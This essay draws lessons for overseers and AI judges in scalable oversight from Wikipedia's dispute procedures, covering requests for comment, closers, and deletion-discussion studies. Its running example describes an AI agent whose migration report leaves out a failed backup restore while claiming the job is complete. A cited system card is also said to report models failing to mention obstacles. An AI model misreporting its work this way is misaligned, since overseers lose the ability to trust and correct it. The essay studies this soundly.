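# Settling disputed judgments in AI oversight: lessons from Wikipedia's dispute procedures

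## What overseers disagree about and what a procedure must settle

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly. An AI agent can produce more code, experiments and reports than its developers have time to read, so people and other AI models share the checking, and both are called overseers. An AI judge is an AI overseer that grades, compares or approves another system's output.

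Some disagreements between overseers come from slips that a second look clears up. Others are contested judgments, where competent overseers see the same material and reach different answers, and somebody has to decide whose answer stands. Wikipedia's volunteer editors face the same problem every day. We can look to them for help with AI judges because they have settled their disputes in public, under written rules, for over twenty years, and researchers have measured how well some of those rules work.

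### Why oversight produces contested judgments

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, uses the alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether the output is any good. Most research work lies somewhere between the two.

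Fuzziness alone does little harm. People recognize buses in photographs very well, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a shape a bus. The problem is what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgment about the output is systematically flawed. Their main example is working out what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a new model. They argue that training makes this worse, because a system that learns from human approval will make its remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. If so, a lone dissenting reviewer deserves more attention than a simple vote count would give.

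Most proposals for scalable oversight, including debate between AI models, break a hard question into smaller ones that a person can answer, and then combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this relies on a single human being able to give a clear and correct judgment on each small question. Some of these questions are themselves fuzzy. For example, even when the question is isolated from the larger problem, experts can disagree about how much one experiment on a model built to misbehave reveals about whether the next model is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Decomposition still helps as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues regard it as open whether that holds for alignment research. A protocol that relies on one correct judge also has no rule for cases where two qualified people answer the same small question differently.

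### Five overseers and an omitted step

Suppose an AI agent is asked to move a company's customer records to a new database. One step, a trial restore from the backup, fails because a file is missing. The agent moves the records anyway and writes a report that lists the steps that worked, omits the failed restore, and states that the move is complete. Five overseers, three people and two AI judges, receive the report, the agent's log and a rule that agents must not submit dishonest reports. Three of the five call the report dishonest and two do not.

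OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". In its November announcement of the models, OpenAI wrote that in two tests they had more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file.

When the five overseers split three to two, the right response depends almost entirely on what caused the split, which the vote count doesn't show. The best classification of causes comes from data annotation, the work of labeling material for AI systems to learn from. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Four of the sources of trouble it identifies apply to the five overseers.

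The disagreement may come from a slip, such as one overseer missing the line in the log where the restore fails. The researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed mostly attributed such errors to fatigue or to shortcuts like judging a text by its keywords. A procedure can easily correct a slip by having somebody point to the line and ask the overseer again.

Overseers may also disagree because evidence is missing. The log does not show whether the error message reached the agent, and if it didn't, the agent was ignorant of the failure, not dishonest about it. A procedure can help here only if the evidence exists and somebody has the power to get it, for example by rerunning the step. Otherwise the five will still be guessing however long they deliberate, and the proper verdict is that nobody can tell.

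Overseers may disagree because the rule is unclear. "Dishonest" could reasonably mean stating something false, in which case the report passes because every sentence in it is true, or leaving the reader with a false belief, in which case it fails. A procedure can remove this disagreement too, if the people who decide the case can also amend the rule or refer the rule to someone who can.

Overseers may still disagree because their values differ. Suppose the rule now forbids any omission that would matter to a reasonable reader. One overseer thinks that reporting a harmless failed trial adds clutter. Another thinks nobody can rely on an agent that chooses which of its failures to mention. Both have read the same log and understand the rule in the same way. A procedure can decide between them, but it cannot remove the difference in their values. Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions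 for differences of values as well as for unclear rules, and an instruction to report every failed step would bring the five verdicts into line. The first overseer would follow that instruction but still think it a bad rule. The dispute would then be about who writes the rules, which may well be a better question to argue over.

Mistaking one source of disagreement for another leads to the wrong remedy. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated all low agreement as annotator error, rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and declined to pay them. This was unfair, and it could not have helped where the instructions or the data caused the disagreement.

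### How much disagreement survives a second look

*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity, offers a rough measure, because its annotators reviewed their disagreements and recorded the reason for each. Their first answers matched exactly on 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. They then corrected their errors and counted as agreement the cases where they accepted that two different answers were both right at once. (Two of the five overseers, for example, could write "incomplete" and "misleading" without disagreeing.) Agreement rose to at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that the annotators kept their different interpretations but accepted the others' as valid.

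An earlier study of offensive-language labeling by Sandri and colleagues (2023), which *Beyond Consensus* (2026) summarizes, used nearly the same four categories and also found subjectivity dominant. Values are likely to matter a great deal in judgments of toxicity and offense. Overseers who read the logs of a database move would probably find more cases of missing evidence and unclear rules, so the proportions should not carry over. But a procedure should still ask the people who disagree to look again and say why they differ before it tries anything more elaborate.

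AI judges can disagree about whether a response complies with an unclear rule. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five open models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. On the rule that a response should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one disagreed in over 85%.

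They measured disagreement by entropy, D = −Σ p(y) log p(y), where p(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y. With logarithms to base 2, the score is 0 when five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 for the three-to-two split over the omitted step, close to the maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no question. He and colleagues then tried two remedies borrowed from law. In one, they told all the judges how to read the rule, for instance narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. In the other, they had a model rewrite the rule until different ways of reading it gave the same result more often. Both remedies reduced disagreement, though on the rule about humanity's benefit only a few of the twelve reading instructions helped.

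However, entropy can be high either because a rule is unclear or because a judge is careless. The five models had between 27 and 70 billion parameters and are weak by the standards of late 2026, so some of the splits that He and colleagues attributed to the rules may have been mistakes by the models. Judges can also score 0 by agreeing on a wrong verdict. Harvey and colleagues stress that human annotators can all misread a concept in the same way, and AI judges that share training data may have correlated errors, which means that they tend to get the same cases wrong.

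Asking an overseer the same question again later is an easy way to get a clue about the source of a disagreement. If the answer changes, the disagreement probably came from a slip. If it stays the same, that suggests a settled reading or a settled value. Annotation teams hardly ever do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report it, in an archive of more than 80,000. Repeating the question to an AI judge takes only a second query, but a judge with a fixed misunderstanding will repeat its mistake.

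### The choices every procedure makes

If a second look doesn't resolve a dispute, it needs an adjudication procedure, meaning rules for who may raise the dispute, who decides it, on what grounds, and how anyone can review the result. Every such procedure involves seven questions, and if the rules leave one out, the people using the procedure will end up answering it by accident.

- Who may file? Perhaps any of the five overseers may, or only a majority, or the agent's developer as well. Filing can also carry a condition. Wikipedia's dispute resolution page requires editors to show that they have discussed the matter with each other before they use almost any of the higher levels.
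- What evidence counts? The deciders may see only the report, or the log too, or they may have the power to order a rerun.
- Who decides? Wikipedia prefers editors who are uninvolved, meaning that they took no part in the dispute and have no stake in its outcome. Harvey and colleagues add a warning about what they call identity: some answers are worthless because of who gave them, as when an AI model fills in a survey meant to collect human preferences.
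- By what decision rule? A majority could settle the omitted step, or unanimity, or the better argument. Wikipedia's policy on consensus ranks the quality of an argument above the number of people who hold it. The rule also fixes what may come out. Several of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that their hard cases were truly ambiguous, and had to produce a single label anyway because the next stage of the work required one.
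- With what reasons? A bare "dishonest" settles one report. A written reason can guide the next hundred, much as precedent does in court.
- What happens when nothing is decided? Either the report stands or it does not, and whoever benefits from the default has a motive to stall. When Wikipedia editors argue over an article's title, the stable title stays in place until they finish.
- Who reviews the decision? He and colleagues observe that courts work under appellate review, while the methods that train AI models on written principles have nothing comparable.

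The source of a disagreement determines which of these choices matters most. When evidence is missing, the deciders must be able to obtain more of it. When a rule is unclear, the procedure needs written reasons and someone with authority over the rule's text. When values differ, the choice of who decides and whether the losing side will tolerate the decision matter most.

### Legitimacy and accuracy

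A decision is legitimate if people, including those who lose, accept it as rightly made, and accurate if it is correct. A panel can rule correctly on the omitted step and convince nobody, or rule incorrectly and satisfy most people. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes normative legitimacy, which is whether an authority deserves acceptance, from descriptive legitimacy, which is whether people in fact accept it. The definition above is descriptive, so legitimacy in this sense can be measured.

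Their experiment shows that people may accept one process more readily than another even when it is no more accurate. They showed American Facebook users real posts, each with a decision to remove it or leave it up, and told them that the decision came from paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. They assigned both the decision and its supposed source at random, so no process was more accurate than another. Participants still rated the expert panel 1.8 points above the algorithm and 1.7 above the jury on a 20-point measure of legitimacy. Ratings varied far more, by about 7.4 points, depending on whether participants agreed with the decision. These were bystanders who read one-line descriptions of a process, and people who have argued a case and received written reasons might respond differently. Still, if a developer asks overseers whether they are happy with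 a ruling, their answers will mostly reflect whether it went their way.

Acceptance still has practical value. An overseer who thinks the rulings are rigged can stop filing disputes, and the procedure then misses the dissent it was set up to address. When overseers disagree about values, there may be no correct answer for a ruling to match, so legitimacy is most of what a procedure can offer.

### Wikipedia's levels, from talk page to Arbitration Committee

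Wikipedia has two tracks for escalation, the passing of a dispute to a decider that has more authority or takes more time and effort to use. Disputes over content, meaning what an article should say, begin on the article's talk page. If two editors get stuck there, they can ask for a third opinion or go to a noticeboard, a public page for one kind of problem, such as whether a source is reliable or an article neutral. The next options are the dispute resolution noticeboard, where volunteers guide the discussion, and the request for comment, which invites outside editors to help settle a stated question. Wikipedia's guide to dispute resolution requests recommends the dispute resolution noticeboard for complex disagreements and the request for comment for simple ones where editors have already made concise proposals. Disputes over conduct, meaning how an editor behaves, start on that editor's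 own talk page and move to the administrators' noticeboard for incidents. The last resort is the Arbitration Committee, an elected body that can ban people from editing. According to Wikipedia's dispute resolution page, the parties must follow the committee's decision, whereas other forms of dispute resolution only help them to agree. The committee does not take disputes over content, which editors argue about most, so no final authority settles them.

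## Requests for comment: closing a discussion without counting votes

No final authority rules on what a Wikipedia article should say, so editors who cannot settle an argument themselves can open a request for comment. Many editors debate a stated question, and then one uninvolved editor, the closer, reads the whole discussion, states its outcome and gives reasons. The closer is not supposed to count votes. About half of all requests include a poll, but Wikipedia's consensus policy treats a poll only as a structured discussion, in which the answers that explain a position with reference to policy carry the most weight.

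### From the question to the close

When ordinary discussion on a talk page has failed, an editor can start a request for comment there by writing a neutral question or proposal and adding a tag that a bot recognizes. The wording has some influence on the answer, so other editors may complain about it. Wikipedia's FAQ on requests for comment advises them to argue about the underlying dispute instead because, it says, a slanted question rarely sways Wikipedians and isn't grounds for halting or restarting the discussion.

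The bot then lists the request by topic and invites a random selection of volunteers. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion*, Zhang (2019) reported 2,360 volunteers. On average, 56.5% of the participants in a request had never edited its talk page before.

Anyone may advertise a request more widely, as long as the notice is neutral and goes to people of all opinions. The consensus policy forbids canvassing, which means inviting only those who favor one side, and sock puppetry, which means using extra accounts to pose as several people. Although nobody counts votes, the closer still uses numbers to judge how most editors read an unclear policy, and a hand-picked group gives a false impression of that. An AI developer could canvass without meaning to, by sending disputed cases to the judges whose past verdicts it liked. Treating five copies of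 one model as five separate judges would be rather like sock puppetry.

Discussion runs for 30 days by default, though it can end earlier or later. If the outcome is not obvious by then, somebody asks for a closer on Wikipedia's closure requests page, and any suitable uninvolved editor can take the case. The closer puts a box around the discussion to mark that it is over and writes a statement at the top. Other editors then make the change to the article, because a closer who made it would soon be arguing over the exact wording and would no longer look neutral.

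An editor who objects to a close normally asks the closer about it first. The closer can clarify the closing statement, change it or withdraw it. If that doesn't resolve the objection, the editor can take the close to the administrators' noticeboard, where other editors discuss whether it should stand. Because consensus can change, an editor can also open a new request on the same question, but other editors disapprove if this happens soon after a close.

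### What a closer may discount

The most detailed guidance for closers is in Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, an essay, meaning that it offers editors' advice without the force of policy. Its first principle is that closers describe what the participants decided and do not decide for them.

Describing a discussion takes considerable judgment, however, because not every comment counts equally. Closers should ignore arguments that are based on a misunderstanding of policy or contain no policy-based reasoning. They should usually discount comments based on a misreading of the question. They give little or no weight to sock puppets and canvassed editors, and if they cannot tell how much these accounts have distorted the discussion, they may have to close it without a result. Closers consider comments that merely express agreement with the previous editor only after the more substantial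 ones.

Writing "strong support" adds no weight to a comment, since otherwise everybody would write it, but admitting to a mild preference can reduce it. This gives editors a small incentive to hide their doubts, which seems a flaw in a procedure that depends on honest reasons.

A closer who discounts short comments as thoughtless can also underestimate how strongly editors object, because editors sometimes write only one line when they think a proposal is too absurd to deserve more.

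Experienced closers do not fully agree about how much numbers matter. Of ten whom Zhang and her colleagues interviewed, six said that a request for comment is not a vote and that they judge arguments by their strength and how well they follow policy. Two said that the majority still matters. According to the advice page, numbers cannot make up for an invalid argument, but they help where a policy needs interpretation or two arguments are about equally strong.

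### Fourteen comments against nine

Suppose the article on a small town has a long paragraph about a chemical spill in 1987, and a request asks whether to remove it. Fourteen editors want to remove it and nine want to keep it. Eight of the fourteen write that they dislike the paragraph because it makes the town look bad. Under the consensus policy, "I just don't like it" usually carries no weight. The other six argue that the spill takes up a third of the article but only a page or two in published histories of the town, so the article gives it undue prominence. The nine who want to keep it reply that national newspapers covered the spill in depth, and that a neutral article has to reflect that coverage.

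A vote removes the paragraph, 14 to 9.

A careful closer sets aside the eight comments. That leaves six editors against nine, and each side has an argument from policy and published sources. The closer checks that the histories and newspaper reports exist and contain what the editors claim. As a very rough guide, the advice page puts "no consensus" results at between 30% and 70% support, and the strength of the arguments matters more near either end. Six out of fifteen is 40%, and neither argument defeats the other, so the closer writes "no consensus" and explains why the eight comments did not count. The paragraph stays, which is the default when there is no consensus.

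A careless closer also sets aside the eight, but then counts the rest and announces a consensus to keep the paragraph, 9 to 6. This looks harmless, since the paragraph stays either way. But editors can treat an attempt to overturn a recent consensus as disruptive, so the six may find it hard to come back with a better proposal, such as a shorter paragraph. "No consensus" would have left them free to try. (A closer who was more careless still would see 14 to 9 and declare a consensus to remove, which is just a vote with some prose attached.)

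Even if all fourteen had given good reasons, their 61% support would still have fallen within the rough range for "no consensus". So a proposal for change needs more support under this procedure than in a majority vote, even when no views are discounted.

A closer using the same procedure would weigh the arguments of the five overseers who split three to two over the omitted step, rather than count their votes. If two of the three who called the report dishonest had only disliked its tone, the closer would set their comments aside, leaving one argument that the report was dishonest and two that it was not. The outcome would then depend on what the rule against dishonest reports means, which the overseers should have been discussing.

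Closing a discussion this way reduces its legitimacy. In the example, eight people took part in good faith and then learned that their comments had counted for nothing. The closer's explanation is most of what they get in return. The advice page recommends that closers acknowledge the arguments they are closing against and explain why those arguments failed, especially when the result differs from what a vote would have produced.

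### Why the closer must be uninvolved

A closer has a lot of discretion over how much each argument weighs, and people easily find their own side's arguments strong. One interviewed closer thought that strong personal views were probably the main reason for bad closes, because a closer who holds them may ignore arguments they dislike and write up their own view as the result. The advice page therefore sets a stricter test than having stayed out of the discussion. Its ideal closer does not care about the outcome at all, and editors who want to close one particular request probably shouldn't. A closer who has made major edits on the topic also gives the losing side an easy way to attack the close, even if the reasoning is sound.

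However, the people who understand a subject best have often taken part in disputes about it. Six of the ten closers mentioned lack of expertise as a reason requests stay open. According to the advice page, closers should know enough to recognize reputable sources and notice when somebody has misunderstood the subject. If they don't, they should leave the case to someone else. In technical fields, that can leave very few candidates. AI developers would run into the same problem if the only people able to judge an agent's work were the people who built the agent.

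Very contentious cases usually go to a panel, typically of three administrators. Four of the ten closers had good experiences with closing jointly, and one said a colleague had shown him that his summary was wrong. Most still preferred to work alone, because panels take a lot of coordination and each member has to read everything.

### What happens without a consensus

When editors discuss a change to an article and reach no consensus, the earlier version normally stays. Wikipedia places the burden of persuasion on whoever wants the change. Otherwise, a determined editor could make a change, prevent agreement, and keep the new text. The advice page suggests that closers state explicitly when an article must return to the version before a disputed edit, because newer editors may not realize this and may start reverting each other.

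The default has exceptions where leaving the article as it is could do harm. If editors cannot agree about contentious material on a living person, they often remove it, even if it has been in the article for years. Editors remove suspected copyright violations immediately and do not restore them without a consensus. Disputed external links stay out until there is a consensus to include them.

These exceptions seem to me more useful for AI oversight than the general rule.

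If a developer's staff cannot agree whether an agent's report is honest, the developer could hold the report back, as Wikipedia does with contentious claims about living people, or let it through, as Wikipedia does with most existing text. The choice should depend on whether holding back an honest report or letting through a dishonest one would do more harm.

### Why a third of requests go stale

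Jane Im, Amy Zhang, Christopher Schilling and David Karger carried out the main study of the process, *Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia* (2018). They collected 7,316 requests that editors opened on the English Wikipedia from 2011 to 2017, and interviewed ten of the most frequent closers. The data are public in Im's *rfc.sql* (2018), and Zhang describes the study in full in her thesis.

Of the 7,087 requests whose endings could be classified, closers formally closed 57.65%. Another 9.48% ended informally, for example when the answer was obvious or the initiator withdrew the question. The remaining 32.86% went stale: the discussion died down, the bot removed the tag and nobody recorded an outcome. The last figure slightly overstates how many disputes went unresolved, because participants sometimes agree and then forget to remove the tag.

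Formal closes were also slow, taking 45.56 days on average. Of those, 16.74 days came after the last comment, while people waited for someone to read the discussion and close it. The average request had about 34 comments from 12 people, but the largest had 2,375 comments from 831. Closers reported spending several hours on their most complicated cases. Few people do this work regularly. Of the 759 editors who had closed a request, 57% had closed only one, while the busiest had closed 352.

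To find out why requests stay open, the researchers read 40 randomly chosen requests that nobody had formally closed. In 22 of them, participants had commented on the discussion itself. Fourteen of these had problems caused by the initiator, such as a vague question, biased wording or canvassing. Four had too much bickering, and in four the answer was so clear that formally closing the discussion seemed unnecessary. The other 18 contained no explicit clue to why they stayed open, though some had attracted hardly anyone from outside the original dispute.

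The interviews add reasons that closers would be unlikely to write on a public page. Six of the ten described requests that were too complicated to make sense of. Three said they leave the most contentious ones to someone with more authority. Two avoid cases involving people they get on badly with. One had closed a dispute between two large factions, and editors held it against them when they later applied for a role on the site. So closers often have the most reason to avoid the disputes that most need closing. A company that lets its overseers choose which disputes to decide should expect the same problem, and would do better to assign the disputes.

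The researchers also trained a model to predict which requests would go stale, using 61 features of the discussion, the participants and the page. The best version was right 75.3% of the time, a modest gain over the 67.2% achieved by always guessing that a request would be closed. The precision and recall that Zhang reports imply that the model recognized only a little over half of the requests that did go stale. All the correlations with closure were weak, but requests with more participants, and more experienced ones, were more likely to be closed, while those with more comments and deeper chains of replies were less likely to be.

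*Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, from MIT News, reported 75% accuracy within a week of the start of a discussion, but that appears to be the figure for complete discussions. Accuracy after one week is above 70% in Zhang's thesis and around 70% in the abstract of her 2019 talk at WikiConference North America, *Supporting deliberation and resolution on Wikipedia*.

The tone and length of the opening question predicted almost nothing by themselves, even though bad questions were the most common problem in the sample of 40. This is probably because the model counted words and emotional terms, which cannot show whether a question is clear. I trust the people who read the discussions over the word counts here.

 

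Zhang and other colleagues had already built a tool, Wikum, that could make long discussions easier to close. Its users summarize a few comments at a time, then summarize the summaries, until there is a short overview at the top. Readers can open any summary to see the comments beneath it. In an early laboratory test, groups finished all of their summaries in Wikum and none in a shared Google document. Eight experienced closers then tried it on real Wikipedia discussions, six alone and two together on a discussion with 202 comments. They could spread the work over several sittings and switch between easy tasks, such as tagging comments, and harder ones, such as summarizing. Wikum helped most with open-ended discussions. But the closers were volunteers, and only four gave interviews afterwards, so the trial is better evidence that Wikum is convenient than that it improves closes. AI models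 can now write such summaries in seconds, though whether they should also decide the outcome is a separate question.

There is little later data. According to the FAQ, editors opened about two requests a day as of 2024, down from about three before 2021, and a typical request attracts between 5 and 20 participants. On the closure requests page in late May 2024, three requests had been open for 48, 49 and 71 days. Those waits are longer than the earlier average, but they do not show that the process has become slower, because a list of unfinished cases will contain slow ones.

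### Whether closers hide their own preferences

The main objection to weighing arguments is that it lets closers pass off their own preferences as the community's. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and left early in its history, has made this objection most forcefully. In *End decision-making by "consensus"*, he calls consensus an "institutional fiction" that hides dissent. He argues that one side wins because it has more senior editors and administrators, and that citing policy then makes the result look principled. Sanger (2026), in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, cites the advice for closers as evidence that they pick a winner among competing views rather than look for a compromise.

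Sanger suggests some alternatives. A randomly chosen part of a large editorial committee could vote on disputes, with one vote for each verified person. Votes could also be weighted as in Community Notes, X's system for adding context to posts. Finally, the rules could require people who bring a dispute to first spend at least 24 hours trying to agree on exactly what they disagree about. The last idea fits the evidence well, because many of the unclosed requests began with a bad question. Verifying voters would prevent sock puppet votes, but a vote would still count the eight editors who just disliked the paragraph about the spill.

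Defenders of the process can reply that closers have to give their reasons in public, where anybody can challenge them. Editors call a close a "supervote" if it reflects the closer's own opinion, which implies that the closer should have joined the discussion instead of closing it. According to Wikipedia's page on supervotes, siding with a minority is not a supervote if the minority's arguments rest on policy and the majority's do not. Closers should not normally rely on arguments that nobody made or impose a compromise that nobody proposed. A biased closer therefore has to influence the outcome through the weight they give to other people's arguments, which everyone can read on the same page.

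In the dispute over Wikipedia's article on the Gaza genocide, public reasons let each side see what the other was relying on, but they could not make either side accept the result. In July 2024, after two months of debate, editors changed the article's title from "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza" to "Gaza genocide". In November 2025 Wales publicly criticized the article. He objected that it stated in Wikipedia's own voice the highly contested claim that Israel was committing genocide, and he wanted the claim attributed to those who made it. Editors who defended the text replied that it followed the weight of expert sources and that government denials did not deserve equal standing. Both sides appealed to neutrality. Wales wanted the article to describe the dispute, much as Sanger wants articles to set out competing views, while the editors who disagreed with Wales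 thought this would make the dispute look more even than the scholarship was.

It is hard to tell how often challenges correct a bad close. Zhang found a list of 80 reviewed closes from 2011 to mid-2017, which two editors had mostly kept by hand. Reviewers upheld 40% of them, and 25% ended with the close withdrawn, overturned or reverted, or the discussion reopened. These 80 are about 2% of the formal closes in the data. In the rest, the losing side may usually have accepted the result, or it may have been too tired to go on. Challenges probably catch closers who ignore the discussion altogether, but they are less likely to catch one who consistently finds one side's arguments slightly stronger, because each close can look reasonable when read alone. Detecting that pattern takes many similar cases closed by different people, which Wikipedia's deletion discussions provide.

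## Deletion discussions: how much depends on who closes

Editors who think an article should not exist can nominate it for deletion. A discussion follows, and a closer decides the outcome, as in a request for comment. Editors of the English Wikipedia nominated about 20,000 articles in 2021. Most deletion discussions are about whether the subject is notable, which on Wikipedia means that reliable sources independent of the subject have covered it in some depth.

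With thousands of similar cases, researchers can easily check whether some closers delete more than others, but it is harder to tell whether the closers themselves cause the difference.

### From nomination to review

Administrators, trusted editors with the technical power to delete pages, can remove vandalism and blatant advertising on sight. Less obvious cases go to a discussion, which normally lasts at least seven days. The nominator states a reason, and other editors argue for keeping the article, deleting it, merging it into another or redirecting its title. If there is no consensus, the article stays. Editors can also improve the article during the discussion. In March 2022, for example, an editor of the Chinese Wikipedia nominated an article on Ukraine's application to join the European Union because it had almost no content. Others expanded it, and 23 days later the closer kept it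 because the complaint no longer applied.

When too few editors have taken part, the closer can relist the discussion, reopening it for another round. Gao and Ji's *Who Decides What Stays and Why* (2026) examined relisting on the Chinese Wikipedia, where closers may relist a discussion up to three times. It found that 95.7% of the relisted entries contained no new discussion. The share of cases on the daily lists that ended in relisting nevertheless grew from 2.4% in 2022 to 47.9% in 2024.

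On the English Wikipedia, an editor who objects to a deletion can ask the administrator responsible to reconsider, and then appeal to a separate board called deletion review. Editors there mainly consider whether the closer read the discussion reasonably, and they can have the article restored.

### One closer, 6,312 decisions

Gao and Ji collected all 47,030 deletion discussions on the Chinese Wikipedia from 2020 to 2024. In 2023 a single administrator, Shizhao, closed 6,312 of them, or 17.3 a day. That was 89.9% of the year's decisions, not counting relistings. (Gao and Ji's counts for individual closers in 2023 add up to 300 fewer than their total for the year. Using the smaller total, Shizhao's share would be 94%.) In 2024 Shizhao and another administrator, Manchiu, together made 86.5% of the decisions.

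On the Chinese Wikipedia, closing seems to have become concentrated mostly because other people stopped doing it, whereas on the Croatian Wikipedia a group took over deliberately. Of the six administrators who did most of the closing on the Chinese Wikipedia, three left the role between 2021 and 2023. Experienced editors can close a discussion as "keep" without being administrators, but most cases end in deletion, which requires an administrator. Replacing administrators is slow because each new one needs the support of 65% to 75% of voters in a community election. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026), a study of Wikipedia's administrators, describes the current ones as still highly motivated and recommends better recruitment.

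These discussions also draw few editors, with a median of two participants, and 31% had only one, usually the nominator. With so few arguments to weigh, the closer decides more or less alone, despite the rules on consensus.

Having one closer does have advantages. Requests for comment often go stale because nobody closes them, whereas Shizhao closed thousands of cases. One person is also likely to apply a fairly steady standard. But if that standard is wrong, the error will affect nine out of ten decisions, and there will be few decisions by anyone else to reveal it. An AI developer that sends every dispute to the same AI judge takes this risk from the start.

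### Overriding the majority

Gao and Ji compared the closer's decision with the majority vote in the 5,920 cases that had at least two identifiable votes. Depending on the year, the two matched in 57% to 67% of cases, and the closer chose a different outcome in 4.2% to 13.3%. The remaining cases had no clear majority or ended in "no consensus". If we exclude those cases, closers agreed with the majority somewhere between 81% and 94% of the time.

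Closers overrode a majority of voters to delete an article about twice as often as they did so to keep one. The exact counts are uncertain because Gao and Ji give 196 and 104 in their text, but the yearly numbers in their chart add up to 206 and 94. About half of the overrides toward deletion came in 2021, and Gao and Ji attribute most of that spike to one closer, Lanwi1, who deleted in 89.6% of cases. In 2023 and 2024, overrides were rare and split about evenly between deleting and keeping.

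Closers are supposed to set aside votes without good arguments, so an override is not necessarily a mistake. The direction of a closer's overrides is more informative than the rate. Shizhao and Manchiu both overrode about 7% of majorities, but Shizhao's overrides favored deletion by two to one, while Manchiu's favored keeping by four to one. An auditor who looked only at the override rate would miss this difference.

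Counts of overturned majorities can mislead about which way a closer leans if we don't know how many majorities of each kind the closer faced. Suppose a closer overturns 10 of 100 majorities for keeping and 10 of 400 majorities for deletion. That is 10% of the majorities for keeping but only 2.5% of those for deletion. Gao and Ji do not report how many majorities of each kind Shizhao and Manchiu faced, so some of the difference between the two closers may come from the cases they closed.

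### How far caseloads explain the gap

In 2020, deletion rates ranged from 53% to 90% across the administrators who closed cases. This range may overstate how much an article's survival depends on the closer, because closers choose their own cases, and Gao and Ji acknowledge that different closers may take different kinds.

Two closers with identical standards can have very different deletion rates if one gets more easy cases than the other. For example, both might delete 95% of articles in easy cases, where nobody defends the article, and 50% in contested ones. A closer with nine easy cases in ten would then delete 90.5% of the time, and a closer with one in ten would delete 54.5% of the time, a gap almost as large as the real one.

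Differences in topic could not produce a gap this large by themselves. Over the five years, deletion rates by topic ran from 73.5% for events to 90% for articles about websites and other internet subjects. A closer who took only internet articles would delete about 16 percentage points more often than one who took only events, but the gap in 2020 was 37 points. The rest must come from some closers taking easier or harder cases within each topic, or from differences between the closers themselves. Only a very uneven division of cases could explain the whole gap, so the closers probably did differ, but these figures don't show by how much.

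Gao and Ji suggest watching what happens to the outcomes when a dominant closer returns after a break. An AI developer can do better by assigning disputes to deciders at random. The caseloads will then differ only by chance, and the likely size of the effect on outcomes is easy to calculate. If two deciders each rule on *n* cases and each upholds a share *p* of the complaints, the standard error of the difference between them is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 400 cases each and 70% of complaints upheld, that is 3.2 percentage points. Two deciders with the same standards would differ by more than about 6.4 points only one time in twenty.

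### Whether closers favored one community

The Chinese Wikipedia is a natural place to look for bias between groups. Schools in mainland China teach simplified characters, while those in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau teach traditional ones. Comments stay in the script they were written in, so Gao and Ji could sort most participants into two communities. The two dominant closers belonged to different communities.

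The closers' slight apparent bias against traditional-script editors may reflect a preference for deletion. The majorities they overrode contained more traditional-script editors than the majorities they upheld, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 100. But traditional-script editors cast 62.8% of the votes to keep articles and 49.3% of the votes to delete them, and closers mostly overrode votes to keep. Any closer who leaned toward deletion would therefore have overridden more traditional-script editors, even without noticing the script. When Gao and Ji analyzed overrides of keep and delete majorities separately, the difference was no longer significant. Deletion rates by the nominator's script also favored different communities on different topics.

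So there was no consistent bias between the communities, but the tests of overrides used only about 300 cases, split between two directions, and could easily have missed a modest bias. A lean toward deletion also disappoints more of the traditional-script editors, whatever the closer's motive, which could make the process seem less legitimate to them.

### Deletions without a reason

In 25.7% of the deletions, Gao and Ji found no explicit reason, only a closing statement that amounted to "Delete." They searched for keywords tied to 17 policy-related reasons, so they may have missed a few that closers worded unusually. They suggest that closers who handle dozens of cases a day may leave out the reasons, but they could not determine the cause. Workload can't be the whole explanation, because closing without a reason was concentrated in 2020 and 2021, before Shizhao took on most of the work.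 The habits of particular closers may matter more.

Closers can explain their decisions at length when they expect a dispute. A Wikipedia page on unusually large debates lists a deletion discussion in which about 145 people wanted to keep an article and about 35 wanted to delete it. Four closers jointly declared "no consensus" and took 1,319 words to explain why. When a closer writes only "delete", an editor who wants to appeal has much less to challenge, since nobody can tell whether the closer misread a source, discounted a vote or simply agreed with the nominator.

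### What counts as a correct decision

In *Analyzing Wikipedia Deletion Debates with a Group Decision-Making Forecast Model*, Mayfield and Black (2019) analyzed 369,592 deletion discussions on the English Wikipedia from 2005 to 2018. When the vote was not tied, closers followed the majority 94.8% of the time. They almost never overruled the majority when deletion led by at least two votes or keeping led by at least four.

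Mayfield and Black also trained a model to predict outcomes from the votes and the text of the comments. It was right 93.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than a model that had only the votes. This suggests that the choice of closer rarely matters once a clear majority has formed. It does not prove that closers count votes, because good arguments change how people vote, and a closer who weighs the arguments will often agree with participants who have weighed them too. Closers have the most influence over ties, discussions with few participants, and the occasional case where they are willing to decide against the majority.

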